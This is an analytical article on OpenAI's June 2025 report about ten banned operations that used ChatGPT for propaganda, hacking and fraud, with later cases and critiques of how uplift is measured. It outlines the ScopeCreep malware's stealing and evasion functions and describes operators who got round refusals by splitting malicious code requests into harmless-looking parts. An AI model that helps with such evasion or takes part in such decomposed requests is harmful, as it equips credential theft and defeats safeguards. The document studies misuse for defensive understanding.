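# OpenAI's June 2025 report on ten malicious operations that used ChatGPT

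## What OpenAI published and how it judged each case

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), published on 5 June, is a 46-page report on people who used ChatGPT for covert propaganda, hacking and fraud. Ben Nimmo, Albert Zhang, Sophia Farquhar, Max Murphy and Kimo Bumanglag wrote it. Each of its ten case studies covers a set of accounts that the company had found and banned. OpenAI later put some of the cases on separate web pages, such as *Operation “Sneer Review”* (2025). These pages are dated 1 June 2025, although their text comes from the 5 June report.

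The report is one of a series on threat actors, the people or groups behind malicious operations. The series began on 14 February 2024 with *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024), in which OpenAI announced that it had closed the accounts of five hacking groups it had found with Microsoft. The groups had ties to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. Further reports came out every few months, and by October 2025 OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) put the total at more than 40 networks.

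### The ten cases

Six of the ten cases are covert influence operations, attempts to sway public debate by people who hide their identity, usually behind fake accounts. Two cases involve hacking, one is a scam, and one involves fraudulent job applications.

| Case | Origin, with OpenAI's hedges | Activity |
|---|---|---|
| IT workers | Not determined; behavior "consistent with" schemes that others have connected to North Korea | Fraudulent applications for remote tech jobs |
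| Sneer Review | Likely China | Covert influence: bulk comments on subjects that matter to China |
| High Five | Apparently the Philippines; connected to a marketing company there | Covert influence: comments on Philippine politics |
| VAGue Focus | Likely China | Covert influence, plus attempts to coax information out of people |
| Helgoland Bite | Apparently Russia | Covert influence: German-language posts around the 2025 election |
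| ScopeCreep | A Russian speaker; no country given | Development of Windows malware |
| Vixen Panda and Keyhole Panda | Infrastructure related to two groups that others have attributed to China | Research, scripting and other support for hacking |
| Uncle Spam | China ("likely" in the summary) | Covert influence: posts on both sides of US political disputes |
| Storm-2035 | Likely linked to Iran | Covert influence: posts on US, British, Irish and Latin American politics |
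| Wrong Number | Likely Cambodia | Task scam: high pay for trivial online work, then demands for money |

OpenAI's evidence for who ran each operation, or where it came from, varied in strength. The people behind VAGue Focus wrote their prompts in Chinese and worked mostly during business hours in mainland China. The Panda accounts used infrastructure related to known hacking groups, which is firmer evidence. For the job applicants, OpenAI had only a similarity in methods. One Sneer Review user wrote in a prompt that they worked for the Chinese Propaganda Department, but OpenAI had no independent evidence of this.

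### How investigators build a case

OpenAI's leads came from different sources. Its own system for detecting hacking abuse picked up ScopeCreep. Meta, the owner of Facebook, supplied the lead for Uncle Spam, whose operators it had already described in 2022. The lead for Wrong Number came when the scammers texted an OpenAI investigator, one of what seem to have been random British phone numbers they contacted.

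Investigators then read the prompts and the completions, meaning the text, code or images that the model returned, and look for the same material outside ChatGPT. If a comment in the chat logs also appears under a TikTok video, the ChatGPT account and the TikTok account probably belong to the same operation. Other off-platform evidence includes websites, code repositories and victims' complaints. OpenAI bans the accounts and, in several of the cases, shares its findings with other companies or the authorities. In the ScopeCreep case, the company hosting the malicious code removed it. High Five's operators seem to have tried several times to come back after OpenAI banned them, and Storm-2035 had returned after a ban in August 2024.

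These findings depend on the record that people leave with a chatbot's company when they use the chatbot for their daily work. OpenAI wrote that AI probably made the job applicants more efficient but "also increased their exposure". ScopeCreep's developer pasted crashing code into ChatGPT, which gave investigators a view of the malware and the servers behind it. The Sneer Review operators had the model draft a performance review that described, step by step, how they ran their accounts. Operators were still exposing their work this way in October 2026, when Huo (2026) reported in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* that Russian operatives had used ChatGPT to write updates for their bosses. Those updates exposed campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia.

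Each case study has four headings. "Actor" gives the group's likely origin and OpenAI's grounds for it, "behavior" describes how the group worked and which tasks it gave the model, "completions" covers what the model produced, and "impact" covers what came of it. OpenAI's evidence is strongest on what people asked and what they got back, because it holds those records, and weakest on impact.

OpenAI's ability to judge these cases is limited partly because it cannot see how the same people use other companies' models. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2025) described actors who seemed to have used, or tried to use, both OpenAI's models and those of another American lab, and by October OpenAI was seeing the use of several models more and more often. It also cannot track a private message once the text leaves ChatGPT. The VAGue Focus operators translated offers to pay for classified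 documents, and OpenAI could not tell whether anyone received them. It cannot follow money either. It knows that the Wrong Number scam had victims only because some of them complained online or demanded refunds, and it declined to estimate how successful the fraudulent job applications were.

### What counts as help

The question that runs through all ten cases is how much uplift the actors got from ChatGPT. Uplift means how much better, faster, cheaper or larger someone's work becomes through AI, compared with what they would have managed without it. It helps to separate four forms:

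- Speed: the same work takes less time, and so costs less.
- Volume: one person can turn out hundreds of comments instead of a dozen.
- Quality: the work is better, which includes fluent text in a language the operator writes badly or not at all.
- New capability: the actor can do something that was previously out of reach.

OpenAI repeatedly judged uplift only by whether its models gave the operators new capabilities. It wrote that it had found no evidence that the two Panda groups gained "novel capabilities or directions" beyond what they could have got from public sources. It applied the same standard to some basic hacking questions from the VAGue Focus accounts, and it called ScopeCreep's features "not particularly novel". OpenAI's next report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), published that October, uses almost the same wording.

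The Wrong Number operators used ChatGPT to translate messages into Kinyarwanda. Under the test, a scammer who does this gains nothing new, because other translation tools are public. But the scammer may now be able to keep up conversations with people in Rwanda all day. That is a large gain in speed and quality, and the scam arguably consists entirely of such conversations.

The baseline has also become looser. In February 2024, OpenAI worked with outside experts to test how much GPT-4 helped with hacking tasks compared with public tools that did not use AI, and found "limited, incremental" gains. In June 2025, it compared ChatGPT with "publicly available resources", which could include a rival's free chatbot. On that reading, a hacker who could have learned the same thing from the Chinese model DeepSeek got no uplift from ChatGPT. This comparison is a reasonable test of whether OpenAI's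 product made matters worse, but it is poorly suited to measuring what AI in general does for hackers.

OpenAI briefly mentions the other forms of uplift. It thought that ScopeCreep's developer was trying to work faster, and in October 2025 it wrote that a Chinese-language phishing group valued "speed and localization" above new offensive capability. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) reports a similar finding from the abuse reports of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which is that threat actors mostly use language models to speed up existing work and rarely for novel attacks. But it also describes an exception from July 2026, JadePuffer, the first documented ransomware operation that a language model performed entirely by itself. So OpenAI's June 2025 answer on new capability may well have been right for the models of that spring, but it does not carry over to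 later ones.

OpenAI does not give the figures needed to measure speed, volume or quality. It names no model versions, so readers cannot tell whether a group had the company's best model or an old one. It uses phrases such as "a cluster" and "a small network" instead of giving the number of banned accounts. It also does not compare the ten operations with similar ones that did not use AI.

The last gap is the most serious for the influence cases. SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) argues that influence can be assessed rigorously only as a change in behavior, measured against what would probably have happened anyway. By that standard, OpenAI had already claimed too much in May 2024, when its *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) reported "no significant audience increase due to our services". Investigators can observe that an audience is small,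 but they can only guess how large it would have been without ChatGPT.

### The Breakout Scale

OpenAI does use a common scale for influence operations, the Breakout Scale, which Nimmo devised in 2020 for the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington. Because the effect of propaganda on people's beliefs is very hard to observe, *The Breakout Scale* proposed comparing operations by how far their content spreads, which researchers can check as it happens.

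| Category | Criterion |
|---|---|
| 1 | The content stays in one community on one platform |
| 2 | It spreads in one community across several platforms, or in several communities on one platform |
| 3 | It spreads in several communities across several platforms |
| 4 | It leaves social media and mainstream news outlets amplify it |
| 5 | Celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people amplify it |
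| 6 | It sets off a policy response or other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence |

OpenAI words the lower categories a little differently from Nimmo, who counted communities. The 2025 report bases them on whether real people picked up the content, and an operation that posts on several platforms gets a 2 even if it has almost no audience. Ratings can also be too high because of inauthentic engagement, meaning likes, comments or followers that the operation produced itself or bought. OpenAI has no formula to account for this, but it warns readers about doubtful figures and, in the case of Sneer Review, makes the rating conditional on them.

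The scale also doesn't measure how much AI contributed to the result. In October 2026 OpenAI exposed a Russian operation in Latin America that it called Dark Clark. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the company rated it Category 5, the first it had disrupted at that level, yet the operators had used ChatGPT mainly to write internal reports. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) reported that local employees who did not know whom they worked for produced much of the material that the operators' front organization published. The operation reached further than any of the six in the June 2025 report, apparently with less AI-written content.

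A low rating can also mislead. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that the scale suits operations meant to go viral but is poorly suited to those that don't need wide exposure, such as efforts to build relationships. VAGue Focus was partly of the second kind, and OpenAI rated only its public posts.

### The "LLM ATT&CK" labels

In the two hacking cases and the job-fraud case, OpenAI uses what it calls the LLM ATT&CK framework to sort the actors' requests under labels such as "LLM Aided Development" (an LLM, or large language model, is the kind of system behind ChatGPT). The labels go back to Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024), the companion piece to OpenAI's first threat report. The appendix to Microsoft's piece defines nine kinds of use, including reconnaissance, vulnerability research and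 evasion of detection. Microsoft meant them to fit into MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' techniques. The June 2025 report also uses three labels that are not among the nine: post-compromise activity, infrastructure profiling and strategic planning.

The labels classify what someone used the model for, not how much it helped, so a long table of them isn't evidence of heavy assistance. For example, "LLM Aided Development" covers both work on a malicious file that ran ScopeCreep's code on victims' computers and a small program that moves the mouse by itself, which the job applicants wanted, possibly for their remote-work setups.

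### Two criticisms

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, criticized a story about the findings by the American broadcaster NPR in Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000's *OpenAI Does a Sinophobia*, objecting that it cited only Nimmo and OpenAI's own threat reports. She said the story let the company pose as a defender against China, which suits its lobbying against regulation, and drew attention away from its responsibility for ChatGPT. She also argued that such reports make it seem normal for a private company to monitor its users on a large scale, without warrants or the limits that bind a government.

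The report gives her some support on lobbying, since it opens by citing OpenAI's proposals for the US government's AI Action Plan and calling for "democratic AI". The coverage was also less precise than the report. A photo caption in NPR's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (Bond, 2025) refers to "10 influence operations", four of them "likely run by the Chinese government". OpenAI described six influence operations and said only that the four cases likely originated in China, which is a weaker claim than government control.

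Outsiders can check some of OpenAI's claims. OpenAI prints screenshots and names channels, companies and websites, so outsiders can look for the public posts and judge whether the posts seem coordinated. They cannot see the chats, so they have to take OpenAI's word that ChatGPT wrote a given comment or that a user gave a certain instruction. The report does not address her point about surveillance, and OpenAI's method strengthens that point. Many of the requests, such as a translation or a piece of code, look innocent on their own. OpenAI explained in October 2025 that it therefore examines patterns of behavior rather than single exchanges, which means following what an account does over time.

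A day after publication, the security expert Bruce Schneier raised a different worry in *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI* (Schneier, 2025). He called such reports a "brief window". He wrote that the models had not been good enough for this work a year earlier, and that a year later the actors would run models on their own machines, where no company could watch them.

He was right about the direction, but the window did not close as soon as he expected. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), published in February, included evidence of Chinese operators using locally run models. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), which OpenAI published in June, described two more groups, likely from China, that had written their posts with ChatGPT. OpenAI could not tell why they had chosen an American model. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI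 bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*, reported further bans that August, and Dark Clark followed in October. These cases don't show how many actors have left, because OpenAI can count only those who stayed, who may be less careful than those who left.

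## How six influence operations used ChatGPT and how far their posts spread

The six covert influence operations in OpenAI's report used ChatGPT in similar ways. An operator prompted it, often in their own language (Chinese in Sneer Review, Persian in Storm-2035), for a batch of short comments in the target audience's language. Fake accounts then posted the comments. In Sneer Review and High Five, other fake accounts replied to the operation's own posts with more generated comments to create the appearance of a lively discussion. Some operators also used ChatGPT to write work documents, such as Sneer Review's performance review and High Five's sales pitches.

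### Sneer Review

The Sneer Review operators posted mainly on TikTok and X, in English and Chinese with a little Urdu. A "main" account, which often seemed to exist for a single post, posted first, and the others replied. The operators disguised the accounts carelessly. One account with a Korean name commented in Urdu, and accounts with Thai and Hebrew names commented in English.

OpenAI named the operation after its attack on *Reversed Front*, a Taiwanese video and board game about resistance to the Chinese Communist Party. (The summary on OpenAI's later web page wrongly describes the target as a Taiwanese "social media influencer".) The operators had ChatGPT write dozens of comments in Chinese criticizing the game. They then had it write a long article, which they posted on a forum, claiming that the game had met with a widespread backlash, at least part of which they had written themselves.

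Some comments praised the closure of USAID, the US government's foreign aid agency, and others condemned it. A few argued that the hardship caused by US tariffs had made the closure necessary. For one TikTok video on the subject, ChatGPT wrote the channel's name, the subtitles and every comment visible in OpenAI's screenshot.

The clearest example of the method is a TikTok video about Mahrang Baloch, a Pakistani activist who has criticized Chinese investment in Balochistan. The video falsely accused her of appearing in a pornographic film. OpenAI saw the operators generate 220 short comments in English and Urdu, and the video displayed 199 comments. OpenAI inferred that ChatGPT had written most of the visible comments, though this isn't certain because the operators may not have posted all the comments they generated. But if real people had written most of the 199, at least 121 of the 220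 generated comments would be missing from the page, which seems unlikely.

The operators also posted one of their TikTok videos, probably this one, on Facebook without generated comments. It got more than 1,000 likes but only 21 shares and no comments, which led OpenAI to suspect fake likes.

ChatGPT made a modest contribution here. One person could type two hundred short comments in perhaps a day. ChatGPT's ability to write in other languages mattered more, since an operator who works in Chinese would otherwise have needed someone who could write both English and Urdu.

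One of the internal documents was an essay on how members of China's public security bodies should cultivate self-discipline and follow Xi Jinping's teachings on the rule of law. Another, a performance review, covered timelines, target platforms and routine tasks, beginning with logging in to each account to check it. The network's behavior on social media closely matched the review, so the review is better evidence about the operation than one user's unsupported claim to work for the Propaganda Department.

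### Uncle Spam and Helgoland Bite

Uncle Spam's operators also argued both sides of an issue, this time American tariffs. They often produced content for opposing sides of US politics in the same working session, and OpenAI thought they wanted to deepen existing divisions rather than promote a position of their own. They also asked ChatGPT for the best times to post, which may have been an attempt to fix a known weakness. Meta had noted in 2022 that the same group usually posted during the Chinese working day, twelve hours off American time.

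They also used ChatGPT's image generator to make logos for invented people and groups, particularly US veterans who opposed the Trump administration. One such Bluesky account used a logo reading "Veterans for Justice".

More worryingly, the operators repeatedly asked for code to collect profiles and follower lists from X and Bluesky, and for help sorting people by personal characteristics and the organizations they belonged to. They could have used this to target propaganda or monitor individuals. OpenAI did not report whether the code worked or whether the operators collected anything.

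Helgoland Bite was connected to an existing distribution network, which most of the Chinese operations lacked. Its operators, apparently in Russia, generated German-language posts about Germany's 2025 election and posts criticizing the United States and NATO. They published them on a Telegram channel called "Nachhall von Helgoland" (Echo of Helgoland), which posed as independent local news and had 1,755 subscribers. A German-language site in the Pravda network regularly copied the channel's posts word for word. The French government agency VIGINUM had already exposed that network of websites as a Russian influence operation. An X account with over 27,000 followers also carried generated posts, many of them supporting the far-right party Alternative für Deutschland (AfD). In one, the account called for a German "DOGE ministry", named after the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, once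 the AfD took power.

The operators also had ChatGPT translate what looked like chat messages from Russian into German. Some were about when to post, and others mentioned payments. The operators also asked ChatGPT for public information about German opposition activists and bloggers, including how to contact them. This suggests they were working with German speakers, or trying to, although OpenAI did not identify any. The channel is public, but no outside investigator seems to have published an account of it.

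### High Five, VAGue Focus and Storm-2035

High Five was a commercial operation that OpenAI connected to Comm&Sense Inc, a marketing company based in Makati. The company had not answered a request for comment when the Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper, published *OpenAI bans PH users behind pro-gov’t drive*. The operators had ChatGPT read posts about Philippine politics, suggest themes for replies, and then write comments of up to ten words in English and Taglish, a mixture of Tagalog and English. The comments praised President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. or mocked Vice President Sara Duterte as "Princess Fiona", the ogre princess from the *Shrek* films. Memes of Duterte as Fiona had already circulated for years, according to Beltran's *Pro-Marcos Jnr Philippines-originated ChatGPT accounts banned over AI misuse*. The operators wrote in their prompts that they aimed to inundate the comment sections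 on Facebook. They generated several hundred comments under one ABS-CBN News report, but the post had about 23,000 in all, so they made little difference even to the number of comments.

The operators of VAGue Focus posed as journalists and consultants to try to collect information. They translated instructions under which the "Visionary Advisory Group", supposedly a Turkish consultancy, would pay $2,000 an hour for interviews about US economic policy. They also polished a letter to a US senator about a nomination, which they may never have sent. In their marketing material, they claimed to use machine learning and to run fake social media campaigns to recruit intelligence sources, but OpenAI found only nine X accounts and one website, which had two Chinese characters in its English contact menu. To judge by the chats, few targets replied. In February 2026 OpenAI described a similar attempt,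 also likely from China, in which a supposed Hong Kong consultancy offered paid work to American officials and analysts. OpenAI found no evidence that any of them replied.

Storm-2035's operators generated about a dozen tweets at a time, in English or Spanish, for accounts that posed as residents of the United States, Britain, Ireland and Venezuela. Many profile pictures showed young women with their faces hidden behind their phones, and some of these pictures had apparently been copied from Pinterest. The accounts supported Scottish independence, Irish reunification and Latino rights, and praised Iran's military. One account that usually posted in English about Scotland suddenly posted in Spanish about Gaza, probably by mistake. A typical tweet got 150 to 350 views and no likes, shares or comments.

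Other researchers have seen very similar accounts. Linvill and Warren's *What's Hiding Under the Kilt?* (2024) described more than 80 X accounts promoting Scottish independence and attributed them to Iran. UK Defence Journal tracked pro-independence accounts that all went silent when Iran lost its internet connection in June 2025 and resumed when it was restored. The disinformation-analysis firm Cyabra reported in *The Bot Network Collapse That Exposed Iran's Influence Operation* (2025) that Iranian fake profiles had 224 million "potential views" and more than 126,000 engagements. Those figures are far higher than OpenAI's, but potential views are not actual views. None of the three sources links its accounts to Storm-2035 by name, so they support the general claim that Iranian accounts pose as Scots, but not OpenAI's specific attribution.

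### The six ratings

| Operation | Reach that OpenAI recorded | Breakout category | Caveats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sneer Review | 25,000 likes on two TikTok videos; about 10,000 views for a typical tweet by the main account | Low end of 3 | Holds only if the figures are authentic |
| Helgoland Bite | 1,755 Telegram subscribers; over 27,000 X followers | Upper end of 2 | Little authentic engagement |
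| High Five | Five TikTok channels with 6,000 to 12,000 followers each; most comments drew no reaction | 2 | Fake comments make the channels' figures doubtful |
| Uncle Spam | Few or no likes on most posts; some accounts with thousands of followers | 2 | OpenAI could not tell whether the followers were real |
| VAGue Focus | One X account with 17,000 followers | Low end of 2 | Account probably hijacked; rating covers public posts only |
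| Storm-2035 | 150 to 350 views for a typical tweet | 1 | No sign that real users spread the posts |

Sneer Review has the highest rating, but it is based on some of the least reliable numbers. Its operators faked most of the comments on at least one of their videos, so they may well have faked the likes too. Storm-2035, at the bottom of the ratings, is below Uncle Spam partly because it posted on only one platform.

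China's foreign ministry told Reuters there was "no basis" for OpenAI's claims, according to Tech Monitor. Reuters' *OpenAI finds more Chinese groups using ChatGPT for malicious purposes* reports that the ministry did not respond, presumably because that version of the story was published earlier. The denial is too general to help settle any of the details.

### Did better tools bring better outcomes?

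When the report came out, Nimmo told NPR that OpenAI had not generally seen the operations get more engagement because of AI. "For these operations, better tools don't necessarily mean better outcomes," he said (Bond). He made a similar point in May 2024, saying that such groups still struggled with "the old problem of how to get people to fall for it" (WKAR, 2024).

The June 2025 figures are consistent with this but only weakly support it. Nimmo also said that OpenAI had caught most of the operations early. When an operation loses its accounts in its first months, it is hard to tell how large it would have become.

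A later case provides better evidence. In February 2026 OpenAI described Fish Food, a group of accounts connected to Rybar, a Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. One user generated seven tweets from a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on six different X accounts. The most-viewed tweet had over 150,000 views and came from an account with more than 600,000 followers. The least-viewed had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. OpenAI concluded that the size of the following probably mattered more than the use of AI to write the text.

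The views differ by a factor of about 2,600 and the follower counts by a factor of about 700, so the difference in followers explains most of the gap in views. The case shows that AI-written text does not find an audience by itself. Because ChatGPT wrote all six tweets, we can't tell from them whether a human writer would have done any better.

The same report describes a user associated with Chinese law enforcement who edited status reports on what they called "cyber special operations". In October 2025, this user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, soon to become Japan's prime minister. The plan included hostile comments, complaints to politicians from fake foreign residents, and accusations of far-right leanings. ChatGPT refused. According to Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026), the user returned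 about two weeks later with a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead anyway, likely with Chinese models on the operators' own machines.

So the operators did not need ChatGPT, though they may still have needed AI. The campaign got little attention. Its YouTube videos had single-digit views, and its most-viewed meme on the art site Pixiv had 108. In another update, the user recorded that their unit had made over 50,000 posts on Western platforms, and that fewer than 150 of them (under 0.3 percent) got more than 300 shares or comments.

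But the user also described harassment of Chinese dissidents, including large numbers of false complaints meant to get their accounts restricted, and claimed that some targets had posted less or given up. View counts don't measure whether harassment like this silences its targets. OpenAI could not verify most of what the user described, though it found that X had restricted the account of one named target, Hui Bo.

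More recent influence campaigns have mostly stayed small. Graphika, a social media analysis company, studied nine state-linked operations and found that all of them used generative AI, often badly, according to the NBC News story *Large online propaganda campaigns are flooding the internet with 'AI slop'* (2025). In June 2026 OpenAI reported on two Chinese networks. The operators of "Data Center Bandwagon" posed as Americans and blamed AI data centers for rising electricity bills, often linking to genuine news stories. Those behind "Tech and Tariffs" made cartoons attacking US trade policy, with instructions to show President Trump but never Xi Jinping. OpenAI put this activity in Category 1, with little or no visible engagement.

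OpenAI had an interest in the subject because it depends on data centers and because related accounts had falsely claimed that ChatGPT users' data had leaked. Still, it did not exaggerate the effect, and it acknowledged that the operators were exploiting concerns Americans already had. Wolens (2026), in *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation*, reports that the Chinese embassy in Washington said it had not read the report but opposed "groundless attacks or smears".

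Two other cases from February 2026 count against Nimmo's view. OpenAI rated both at the low end of Category 4 because news outlets had published their articles. In Trolling Stone, people in several countries defended Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina. They used ChatGPT to translate articles about the case from Russian into Argentinian Spanish, and regional news sites published some of them. In No Bell, a user who was probably in Russia wrote long articles praising Russia and criticizing the West. African news sites published many of these under the name "Dr Manuel Godsin", who was presented as a Norwegian-trained scholar but does not appear to exist.

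The quality of the text probably mattered in these cases, because an editor may accept a fluent 1,000-word commentary and reject a clumsy one, whereas a ten-word comment takes little skill to write. The operators also tried to hide their use of AI by removing em dashes, which left one article in Ghana garbled. However, OpenAI could not tell how the Argentinian articles were accepted, and both operations did badly on social media. Placing AI-written articles in news outlets was not new when Nimmo spoke. Tech Monitor noted that earlier in 2025 OpenAI had banned accounts whose AI-written articles criticizing the United States had appeared in mainstream Latin American outlets.

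Operators may also judge success by something other than readership. Trolling Stone's instructions required 20 posts a day from each fake account, plus daily progress updates. High Five's operators included statistics about their campaign in their sales pitches. Operators whose bosses or clients count posts benefit from a tool that produces more, even if nobody reads them.

### Measuring AI's effect on a propaganda site

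The most careful measurements come from academics who studied a single Russian outlet. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) examined DC Weekly, a fake American news site. At first its operators copied articles almost word for word, largely from the Russian state broadcaster RT and the hyperpartisan American site The Gateway Pundit. On 20 September 2023 they began using an OpenAI model to rewrite articles, many of them from Fox News. The researchers could date the change because the wording suddenly became original and because one article included a notice that GPT-3 had generated it. They compared 22,889 articles from before and after the change.

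After the switch, the site's daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. Production had dropped in the two months before the switch, so the researchers used the busier period before that as their baseline, which makes the estimate more cautious. They could not rule out another change at the same time, such as extra staff.

The range of subjects also seemed to widen. The researchers estimated the share *p*ᵢ of each article that belonged to each of 28 topics and calculated the entropy, −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ, which is zero for an article on one topic and higher for a more mixed one. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45. But this measures how mixed each article was, not how many subjects the site covered. The change of sources is more convincing evidence. With AI, the operators could translate Russian reports and add a slant to mainstream ones, so they no longer depended on a few sites that already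 had the tone they wanted.

To test persuasion, the researchers showed 880 Americans articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten published before the switch and ten published after it. Both sets made readers more likely to agree with the article's main claim. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods. Stanford HAI's *How Persuasive Is AI-Generated Propaganda?* summarizes an earlier experiment that found GPT-3's articles nearly as compelling as real propaganda.

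These findings are compatible with Nimmo's if the obstacle for most operations is distribution. *InfoOps Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI models will assist state propaganda, assumes that the cost and speed of writing used to hold such campaigns back. That may be true of a site that must publish every day, but it was hardly the main problem for Storm-2035, whose accounts had few followers and would have gained little from more tweets.

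DC Weekly could reach people through social media and a wider network of outlets. Wack and colleagues think that the rewritten articles mainly made the site look like a working newspaper while its operators planted more than a dozen invented stories in it. Tens of thousands of social media users, including members of the US Congress, repeated its false story that Ukraine's President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts. The rewritten articles may have helped that story pass as news even if hardly anyone read them.

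## What ChatGPT added to the ScopeCreep malware and to two Chinese hacking groups

ChatGPT could plausibly have helped the hackers in OpenAI's June 2025 report more than it helped the propagandists, because it is good at fixing code and hackers need working code rather than an audience. The report covers two hacking cases. In one, a developer used ChatGPT while building new malware. In the other, people connected to two established Chinese groups used it for a wide range of technical work.

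### ScopeCreep

ScopeCreep was Windows malware that its Russian-speaking developer hid in a fake copy of Crosshair-X, a popular tool that draws an aiming mark on the screen in video games. The developer put the fake copy in a public code repository, where players could mistake it for the original.

When a player ran the malicious program, it started a loader, which downloaded the rest of the malware from the attacker's server. The malware then tried to gain higher privileges on the computer and to keep running unnoticed. It collected the passwords, cookies and login tokens stored in the victim's browser and sent them to the attacker. Each new infection set off an alert in a Telegram channel.

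Several functions served only to hide this activity. The malware ran inside a legitimate program, scrambled its code to slow analysts, and tried to exclude itself from antivirus scans. It also sent its traffic through intermediary computers so that the traffic seemed to come from near the victim.

The developer also took precautions with ChatGPT. They signed up with temporary email addresses and abandoned each account after one conversation about one small change to the code. On its own, such a conversation would often have looked like ordinary programming help.

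The developer already understood Windows internals, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that ChatGPT came up with the fake gaming tool or the overall plan. The model debugged a failing web request and helped with errors in the server's security certificates. It also helped move the server software from a basic setup to one suited to regular use, and worked on the code for the Telegram alerts. The most plainly harmful request was for a way to exclude the malware from antivirus scans, and OpenAI's list of tasks suggests that the model helped with this too.

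These tasks look like repairs to something the developer had largely built. But OpenAI also wrote that the developer kept asking ChatGPT to implement further features, and that "as a result" the malware had a range of techniques for spreading, hiding and stealing data, suggesting that ChatGPT played a much larger role. The later web version of the case, OpenAI's *Operation “ScopeCreep”* (2025), omits "as a result", and with it the claim that ChatGPT's help produced this range. Outsiders can't tell which version is more accurate.

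Despite taking precautions, the developer exposed details of the operation by pasting code and stack traces into ChatGPT when the malware crashed. A stack trace is an error log that lists the functions a program was running when it failed, often with the names of the files they came from. Code that contacts a server usually contains the server's address. From this material, OpenAI learned about the developer's tools and about live command-and-control servers, which send instructions to infected machines and receive the stolen data. OpenAI did not explain how it connected the throwaway accounts, but names that recurred across error logs may have helped.

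OpenAI found no sign that the malware had spread widely. Samples had appeared on VirusTotal, a website that checks suspicious files with many antivirus programs, and OpenAI thought the malware was probably already in use. It believed it had caught the operation early and that the repository's removal may have limited the damage, but it did not say how many victims there were.

### Keyhole Panda and Vixen Panda

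The accounts in the other case used infrastructure related to Keyhole Panda (also called APT5) and Vixen Panda (APT15). The users wrote in Chinese and English. OpenAI divided the users by the kind of work they did, but did not say which hacking group made which request.

Much of the work resembled ordinary IT work. The users asked about firewalls and VPNs, developed web and Android apps, and prepared software to install on offline computers. They also asked about running language models such as DeepSeek on their own machines.

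Several users researched the US military and its suppliers. They looked for public information on US Special Operations Command, satellite communications, the locations of specific ground stations, and government identity cards. They also asked how the networks that carry classified US communications work and which companies support them. A list of suppliers could help a spy agency choose whom to hack, even if each fact is harmless by itself.

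Other requests were closer to an attack. The users asked for a script to try many username and password combinations on file servers, and for better scripts for finding which services a server offers to the network. OpenAI's table of tasks also includes ideas for exploiting vulnerabilities and ways to make malware harder to analyze. These are among the most clearly offensive requests in the case, but the accompanying text does not discuss them.

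One user was writing code to make a fleet of Android phones post and like content on Twitter, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok by simulating swipes and taps. Such a system would be more useful for a covert influence operation than for breaking into a network.

Another user researched how to automate penetration tests, which are simulated attacks that companies use to find weaknesses in their own networks. The user wanted a language model, such as ChatGPT or DeepSeek, to read the results of a network scan and write the next command. The model would then receive that command's output and write another, and so on. OpenAI did not report whether the user got this to work.

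### What the verdicts measure

OpenAI found no evidence that the users of the Panda accounts had gained any capability beyond what public sources offer. For ScopeCreep, it assessed the malware rather than the developer, calling its functions "not particularly novel". Other malware could already do these things, but that doesn't show whether this developer could have written ScopeCreep without ChatGPT. OpenAI also didn't say whether the developer's attempt to work faster succeeded.

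Neither verdict measures the time saved. Suppose a certificate error would take a developer an evening of searching forums to fix, and ChatGPT solves it in five minutes. The developer has gained no new capability, because the answer was already public, but they have saved most of an evening and will probably save another when the next error comes up.

OpenAI's verdicts don't measure how much skill the model replaced. Public documentation only helps people who can find the right page, understand it and adapt it to their own code. ChatGPT does part of that work, so a weaker programmer may finish a project they would otherwise have given up. This probably mattered less for ScopeCreep's developer, who knew Windows well. OpenAI did not describe how skilled the individual Panda users were. It called the VAGue Focus users inexperienced but judged them by the same test.

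In October 2025 OpenAI reached similar verdicts on three more hacking cases.

| Case | Verdict on new capability | Other uplift that OpenAI acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| ScopeCreep (June) | Functions "not particularly novel" | An attempt to speed up development |
| Keyhole Panda and Vixen Panda (June) | No evidence of capabilities or directions beyond public resources | None |
| Russian-speaking malware developer (October) | Same wording as for the Panda groups | None |
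| Korean-language operators (October) | No evidence of novel capabilities beyond what is public | None |
| Phish and Scripts (October) | No evidence of capabilities beyond well-documented public techniques | "Incremental efficiency", including faster coding and fewer language errors |

The Russian-speaking developer seems to have belonged to a criminal group. When ChatGPT refused direct requests for malicious code, the developer asked for separate components that looked harmless and probably assembled them elsewhere. The refusals made the work less convenient but did not stop it.

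The Korean-language accounts overlapped with a campaign that the security company Trellix had described, in which hackers sent deceptive emails to South Korean diplomatic missions. OpenAI found no evidence that its models had generated the malware used in that campaign.

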